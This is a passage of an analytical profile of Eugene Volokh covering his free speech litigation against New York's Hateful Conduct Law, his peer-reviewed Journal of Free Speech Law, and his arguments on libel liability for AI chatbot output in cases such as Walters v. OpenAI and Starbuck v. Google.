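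His second reason was editorial control. For three years the Post had left the bloggers alone, but in 2017 its editors began removing vulgar words from quotations. Volokh did not swear in his own prose, but he defended quoting swear words with the use-mention distinction, as he later defended quoting slurs in class. He conceded that readers can usually work out a word from its first letter and a dash, but worried that the rule would spread to ethnic slurs, offensive team names and disputed pronouns.

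Volokh's argument rested on a small matter, the dashes the Post put in swear words, and he admitted that he might have been too rigid about them, though he was sure he was right about the paywall. He wrote that money was not a factor, because the blog earned very little per hour of work and might earn less at *Reason*. The Post's editing also did not address Grimmelmann's complaint, since blanking out a swear word doesn't make a post more accurate or reveal who pays its author.

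### Volokh v. James

Volokh later became a plaintiff because of the blog's comment section. In May 2022 a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and livestreamed the start of the attack on the video site Twitch. Twitch cut him off within two minutes of the first violence, after at least one user had reported him, but copies of the video spread elsewhere. The state legislature responded by passing the Hateful Conduct Law.

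The law, as described in the Second Circuit's *Volokh v. James* (2025), defines hateful conduct as using a social media network to "vilify, humiliate, or incite violence against" a group because of race, religion, sex, disability or a similar characteristic. A network must give users an easy way to report such conduct and publish a policy that includes how it will respond to reports. A network that knowingly fails to comply faces a penalty of up to $1,000 a day. The law doesn't require anyone to remove content. A 2020 bill that would have required networks to remove or block hate speech within 24 hours of a complaint never passed, according to the New York State Bar Association (2026).

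Volokh sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, two days before the law took effect. The video site Rumble and its subsidiary Locals joined him, and the free speech group FIRE supplied lawyers. The state did not dispute that a legal blog with public comments could count as a social media network.

Most speech that vilifies or humiliates a group is legal in the United States. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled for an Asian American band called The Slants after the government had refused to register the band's name as a trademark because it considered the name demeaning. Volokh argued that New York was forcing him to publish a policy about lawful opinions that the state had singled out for disapproval. In a press release quoted in Reason's *District Court Halts New York Law Forcing Online Platforms To 'Respond'*, he said this was as unconstitutional as "targeting 'unpatriotic' speech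 or anti-police speech".

The state replied that the law only required businesses to tell customers how they operate. Courts apply a lenient standard to rules that make a company disclose plain facts about its services, which is why New York City may require chain restaurants to post calorie counts. The state said a site could write its policy in any terms it liked and need not mention hateful conduct.

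Judge Andrew Carter sided with Volokh in February 2023 and blocked the law, finding that it "forces Plaintiffs to publish a message with which they disagree" (quoted in *New York's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law Preliminarily Enjoined*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2023). He also doubted that a reporting tool would do much to prevent mass shootings. When the state appealed, Volokh wrote that he was glad, because he expected to win again and set a binding precedent (*N.Y. AG Appeals, to Defend Law Mandating Posting of "Hateful Conduct" Policies*, The Volokh Conspiracy).

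Volokh's challenge to New York's law on hateful conduct online remains undecided. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, concluded that the law was unconstitutional if it required sites to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct in their policies, but constitutional if a general policy and a general complaints button were enough. Over one judge's dissent, the court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, to decide what the law required.

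At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Jenny Rivera asked the state's lawyer why the legislature would pass a law that required so little, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2026). A month later she joined a 4–3 majority that agreed the law required little. The majority held that an ordinary "report" button is enough, that a site need not answer complaints, and that it can satisfy the policy requirement by announcing that it never removes anything. Judge Michael Garcia, dissenting in part, accused the majority of cutting the definition of hateful conduct out of the statute. He warned that the resulting uncertainty "increases the risk of arbitrary and abusive enforcement", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026).

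The case then went back to the Second Circuit, which ordered further briefs. In the column *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct*, New York lawyers Mann and Polster (2026) predicted in July that the court would lift Judge Carter's order and let the law take effect. In August, a federal judge dismissed a separate challenge by Elon Musk's company X to a later New York law on disclosing how platforms monitor hate speech (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech*, 2026).

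Volokh can still argue that the New York court's reading of the law fails the Second Circuit's condition. The Second Circuit had approved of the law only if a site's policy need not "affirmatively encompass" the state's category, while the New York court said that a policy must be "broad enough to encompass" it. But the argument is weak, because a site that says it removes nothing does not single out any opinion. If he loses, he will have to add a reporting button and a one-sentence policy to his site, which is much less than he feared when he sued.

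### A journal edited by professors and judges

In 2021 Volokh launched the *Journal of Free Speech Law* with a grant from the Stanton Foundation. He became editor-in-chief, and the law professors Jane Bambauer and Ashutosh Bhagwat joined him as executive editors. UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Bhagwat to co-edit new peer-reviewed law journal* describes a "robe & gown" board of judges and professors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then on the California Supreme Court.

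Students choose the articles at ordinary law reviews. Authors send a manuscript to dozens of these journals at once, and when one accepts it, they use the offer to press a more prestigious one for a quick decision. Many student editors can see who wrote an article and where that person teaches, and they can use this information when they can't tell whether the article says anything new. The students work hard, especially on footnotes, but few have studied a subject for more than a year or two.

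Volokh wanted people who already knew the field to choose and edit the articles. He also wanted work that would be useful to judges and practising lawyers, which judges are well placed to recognise. Authors remove their names from their submissions and explain what is new in a page or less. They may not submit the article elsewhere while they wait, but the journal promises an answer within 14 days, or within 21 around major holidays. The average during the first round of submissions was six days, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Submit to the Peer-Reviewed Journal of Free Speech Law*. Authors get the reviewers' comments even if the article is rejected. Articles don't compete for a fixed number of places in an issue. One of the three executive editors edits each accepted article.

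In late 2025, Volokh reported on The Volokh Conspiracy that the *Journal of Free Speech Law*'s most recent articles had come out three to five months after submission, including the time authors spent revising. The fastest ever took two and a half months. He contrasted this with leading student journals that would not consider manuscripts again until February and probably would not print them until the end of 2026, which could be too late for an article about a pending case.

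The two-week promise makes exclusivity a small burden, but it also limits how much checking a reviewer can do. In many other academic fields, peer review takes months. A specialist can reject a weak legal argument in an afternoon, but testing a historical claim against the sources takes longer. Free speech scholars may also recognise each other's work despite the anonymity, since they often circulate drafts. A young academic seeking a job may still prefer a famous student journal, because hiring committees know its name.

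A small group of editors could also favour its own side. In its guidelines, the journal welcomes arguments for both narrower and broader speech protection, and its early authors included scholars as different as Jack Balkin of Yale and Philip Hamburger of Columbia. By late 2025 it had published over 100 articles, and Volokh counted citations to them in 13 court cases and over 400 articles. That is a respectable start, but without figures for similar articles in student journals, the counts can't show whether the journal's editors choose articles better than students do.

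Volokh wrote or co-wrote three of the pieces in the first issue. The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Issue of the Journal of Free Speech Law Now Online* lists his introduction, titled "Robe and Gown", and two contributions to a symposium on social media. In one, he and Adam Candeub interpreted part of Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. They argued that its protection for removing "otherwise objectionable" material covers only material similar to the obscenity, violence and harassment on the law's list.

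In the other, "Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?", Volokh argued that the government could probably require large platforms to host posts regardless of viewpoint, as telephone companies must carry every call, but could not tell them what to recommend. He was objecting to powerful institutions singling out opinions for disfavour, as he did when he later sued over having to publish a policy, though the two positions may seem inconsistent. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made his argument about hosting harder to sustain by treating a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed as the platform's own expression.

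His calls for submissions contain no separate rule for the editors' own work. None of his three pieces was among the two ordinary submissions in that issue, so they did not need his colleagues' approval through anonymous review. But Volokh, the editor-in-chief, writes so much that the question of how to review editors' work will come up again, and publishing a rule that sends their articles to outside reviewers would take the journal very little effort.

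## The move to the Hoover Institution and his work on AI

In September 2023 Volokh announced on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that he was leaving UCLA for the Hoover Institution. He became a visiting fellow there on 1 September and, after finishing his UCLA duties, a senior fellow on 1 July 2024. In the blog post *My Move to the Hoover Institution*, he compared the new post to a permanent, tenured research professorship with no teaching. Hoover has its own endowment and board, and its director is Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State.

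Volokh was 56 and was not really retiring. He planned to continue his research, blogging and occasional litigation "with more institutional support". Hoover's contract guarantees academic freedom and job security, as Stanford's does for its tenured professors. He also said that his blog would keep its editorial independence, which had been one of his reasons for leaving the Washington Post.

He expected to feel at home politically at Hoover, which he placed on the centre-right. His "sense", for which he gave no figures, was that the typical Hoover scholar was much closer to the typical American voter than the typical professor at a top-20 law school was. Adam Bonica and colleagues, who used campaign donations to estimate lawyers' politics, found in 2018 that about 15 per cent of law professors were conservative, compared with 35 per cent of lawyers, which gives some support to his view of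 law schools.

Volokh now holds Hoover's Thomas M. Siebel fellowship. He and Jane Bambauer, a University of Florida professor and his co-editor at the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, make *Free Speech Unmuted*, a video podcast that explains free speech disputes in plain English. Episodes listed on The Volokh Conspiracy cover flag burning, doxing, the Trump administration's dispute with Harvard, and whether people can sue AI companies over their products' output. Volokh began working on that last question before he left UCLA.

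### Search results and robot judges

Volokh first argued that a computer's output could be protected speech in a 2012 paper about search engines, written with the lawyer Donald Falk. Google commissioned the white paper, according to UCLA School of Law's list of his publications. American regulators were then investigating whether Google ranked its own services above its rivals'. Volokh and Falk argued that because people at Google decided how its software should sort search results, a page of results expresses the company's judgement about what the user will find useful, much as a front page expresses an editor's judgement about the news.

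That year, Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, objected in the *New York Times* that computers make enormous numbers of automatic choices, and that calling them all speech would put much ordinary business beyond regulation. But in 2014 a federal judge in New York accepted an argument much like Volokh's. He dismissed a suit by democracy activists against the Chinese search engine Baidu, which had left their writing out of its results.

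In his 2019 article "Chief Justice Robots," Volokh asked whether software could ever decide cases. He proposed accepting software as a judge if its written opinions persuaded expert readers as well as a good human judge's did, regardless of how it produced them.

### "Large Libel Models?"

In March 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT about people in the news. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the answers included a false statement that a man he calls R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, backed by an invented Reuters quotation. Other prompts produced false reports of sexual harassment accusations against several law professors. Volokh wondered about the legal consequences, and that August he published "Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output". The title is a pun on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which compose text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Libel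 is a false factual statement, in writing or a similar lasting form, that damages someone's reputation.

An AI company's first defence might be Section 230. That law protects a service against claims over information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Volokh argued that if a model composes an accusation that appears in none of its sources, the company that built the model is at least partly responsible for creating the accusation, so it doesn't come from "another" provider. He repeated the argument in 2026 in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, adding that in an ordinary Section 230 case the victim can at least try to sue whoever wrote the post. If the law also covered text that a model invents, the victim would have nobody to sue.

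Supporters of immunity reply that a model learns from text other people wrote and responds to a prompt the user wrote. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) argues for extending Section 230 to AI output, subject to conditions. The reply works for a chatbot that copies a false accusation from a website, but poorly for R.R., since nobody had written the accusation before. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley opposed blanket immunity but thought that whether immunity applied would depend on each system's technical details. A system can repeat a source almost word for word in one sentence and depart from it in the next.

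Volokh also argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a company's warning that its chatbot makes mistakes can't work as a waiver. At most it binds the user who accepted the terms, and R.R. never agreed to anything. A newspaper can likewise be liable for printing a damaging rumour even if it adds that the rumour may be untrue. Labelling a story as fiction is different, because no sensible reader would then take it as a factual report.

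Volokh himself raised a good objection in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*. He thought perhaps the strongest argument for immunity was that a chatbot's answer can be a useful first attempt at research, which the user then checks. That argument fits a journalist or a scholar, but an employer with fifty applicants may simply drop the one the chatbot called a fraudster, and the applicant will never find out why.

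### Telling the company

To win an American libel case, the person suing usually has to show that the publisher was at fault, as well as that the statement was false. How much fault they must show depends on who they are. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the likelihood that it was. A private person can usually win by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, though on matters of public concern they can then generally recover damages only for proven harm. On purely private matters the Constitution might allow liability without any fault, but almost every state requires negligence anyway.

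Nobody at an AI company is likely to know in advance that its model will invent a conviction for R.R. But Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that once R.R. writes to the company to point out that the quoted article doesn't exist and that no court has any record of the case, someone there knows about the falsehood. The company could keep a list of such claims and check each answer against it before showing it to the user, without retraining the model. If it does nothing and the accusation keeps appearing, it is acting with knowledge or recklessness, and even a public figure could win a libel suit.

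Under a similar rule, bookshops can already be liable for selling a libellous book once they know what is in it. Volokh would require AI companies to act only when an accusation has no source at all, not to investigate every disputed news story. He accepted that a filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent sentences, but he put the burden on the company to prove that filtering was impractical. He doubted that a company whose model scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam could prove it was unable to detect one man's name alongside an embezzlement conviction.

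Events have supported Volokh's view that such filtering is feasible. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery. But a filter that blocks a name also blocks true statements about that person. An AI company that receives a complaint has an incentive to block too much, like the employers in Volokh's argument about harassment law, and a politician with a real conviction could complain too. Volokh's exception for disputed facts helps only if the company investigates the complaint.

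For libel suits by private people, Volokh also suggested borrowing a test from product liability law, which asks whether a safer design was reasonably available. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he compared a careless model design to a design defect in a product. A company might be negligent, for example, if it could have checked quotations against real sources and didn't. He conceded in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that this approach could be costly, partly because juries would have to decide which technical designs were feasible, as they already do for cars and medicines. John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, reviewed the article for the website JOTWELL. He was mostly persuaded, particularly by the argument that AI companies are far more exposed to libel suits than traditional platforms, but he called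 the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim" than Volokh supposed.

### Protected, and still libel

Also in 2023, Volokh wrote "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" with Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Peter Henderson, who works on both law and computer science. They argued that the First Amendment generally protects what AI programs produce. The companies that design the programs have a right to speak, and users have a right to read the answers and to use the programs in their own writing, even though the programs themselves have no rights. The readers' interest could be enough by itself to protect the output. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without deciding whether the foreign government had a right to send it.

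This is compatible with libel law. Newspaper articles are protected speech, but people can still sue newspapers for libel. Protection means that the government needs a recognised reason to punish speech, and defamation is one. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, applied the same rule to AI. Under it, a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would be unconstitutional, but R.R. could still sue for libel.

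Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, rejected the premise in "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024). He argued that a company doesn't express anything through a model built to produce almost any text on request, because its engineers haven't chosen any given sentence, don't know it exists and might disagree with it. He was particularly concerned about dangerous output, such as help with making weapons. If every answer is protected speech, a safety law that restricts answers by content may have to pass the hardest test in constitutional law.

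Salib is persuasive about the engineers, because nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before it appears, as a newspaper's editors would. Volokh's argument from readers' rights is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the engineers meant. However, people wrote the foreign propaganda and meant it, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether readers have the same right to text that no one meant. Jack Balkin of Yale would treat AI output more like commercial advertising, which the First Amendment protects less. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled.

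Public figures have to prove actual malice in libel cases only because the First Amendment requires it. If AI output isn't protected speech, as Salib argues, a state could let them sue chatbot companies on much easier terms than they can sue newspapers. Volokh's view protects AI companies from censorship and also makes them harder to sue for libel.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who founded a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation. The complaint had nothing to do with Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights commentator. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's summary described the complaint as accusing Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

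Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him without a trial, on three independent grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. As the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI stated in its terms that answers might be wrong. Riehl also had the real complaint and soon realised that the summary was false. She also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. Finally, Walters could not recover damages because he admitted that the statement had not harmed him, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

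The first ground weakens Volokh's argument about disclaimers only slightly, because Cason relied on OpenAI's general warning together with facts about a single well-informed reader. Most people who look someone up don't have the court papers at hand. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the case so weak that it offered few lessons, but noted that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, suits of this kind can no longer succeed.

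The finding on negligence is more of a problem for him. Cason gave OpenAI credit for following standard industry practice. If that is all reasonable care requires, a company can defeat Volokh's design argument by being no more careless than its competitors. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also didn't test his argument about notice, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would be false. None of the three grounds concerned Section 230.

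### The newer cases

By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine AI libel suits in American courts. In one, a Minnesota solar company called Wolf River Electric says that Google's AI Overview, the summary that can appear with search results, falsely stated that the state attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking over $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private figure, the case could test Volokh's negligence theory much better than *Walters* did, because the statement reached the public and the company claims real losses.

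The two newest suits on his list are less dramatic. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud, and he had settled the case. A court had found that he sold unregistered securities but had made no finding of fraud. Answers from Google's AI and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, allegedly stated that a federal court had ruled that he committed fraud. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), Volokh observed that people often sue newspapers for overstating a document in this way. He thought Grok's answer was right about the SEC and apparently wrong about the court. The real source makes the error easier to understand, but it didn't contain the false part, so his Section 230 argument still applies.

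A Munich court had meanwhile ruled against Google. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the interim injunction of 28 May, which held the company directly liable for an AI Overview that tied a publisher to subscription scams, though none of the linked sources did so. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse making it. Volokh, relying on press reports, thought American courts would probably reason similarly, though a temporary injunction would be harder to get. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the court also held that free speech doesn't protect AI statements because an algorithm produced them, and Volokh differs with the judges on this point. Google said it would appeal.

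The best American test of Volokh's notice argument so far is *Starbuck v. Google*. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, after settling a suit against Meta over its chatbot. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh contrasted the complaint with *Walters* because Starbuck said he had warned Google, and such a warning could help prove actual malice.

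Starbuck says he first complained publicly in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day, but two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's lawyers received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements from the following two months, including false reports of sexual assaults, a criminal record and a shooting. Google has not argued that any of them is true.

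On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Delaware lets a claim go forward if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Adams (2026) thought it possible that the letters had identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who could stop them, and that those people had done nothing. Her reasoning is very close to Volokh's argument, though she didn't cite him. Starbuck will eventually have to prove what particular people at Google knew, which may be hard when a letter goes to the legal department and a different team runs the model. Adams declined to rule on Google's disclaimers without evidence of what users had seen. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion, and it assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory.

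Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on answers from Google's AI. The answers allegedly included statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the AI a liar and then asking the court to believe it. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026) also discusses this decision in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Google has the better argument, because a model produces an account of its own design the same way it produces a false biography. The answers therefore prove little unless Google's records support them.

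Volokh and Bambauer discussed the ruling six days later on *Free Speech Unmuted*. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) lists Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules" and a possible wave of expensive suits against AI companies among their topics. Starbuck's two letters to Google's lawyers, which neither side had shown to the judge, matter most to Volokh's argument.
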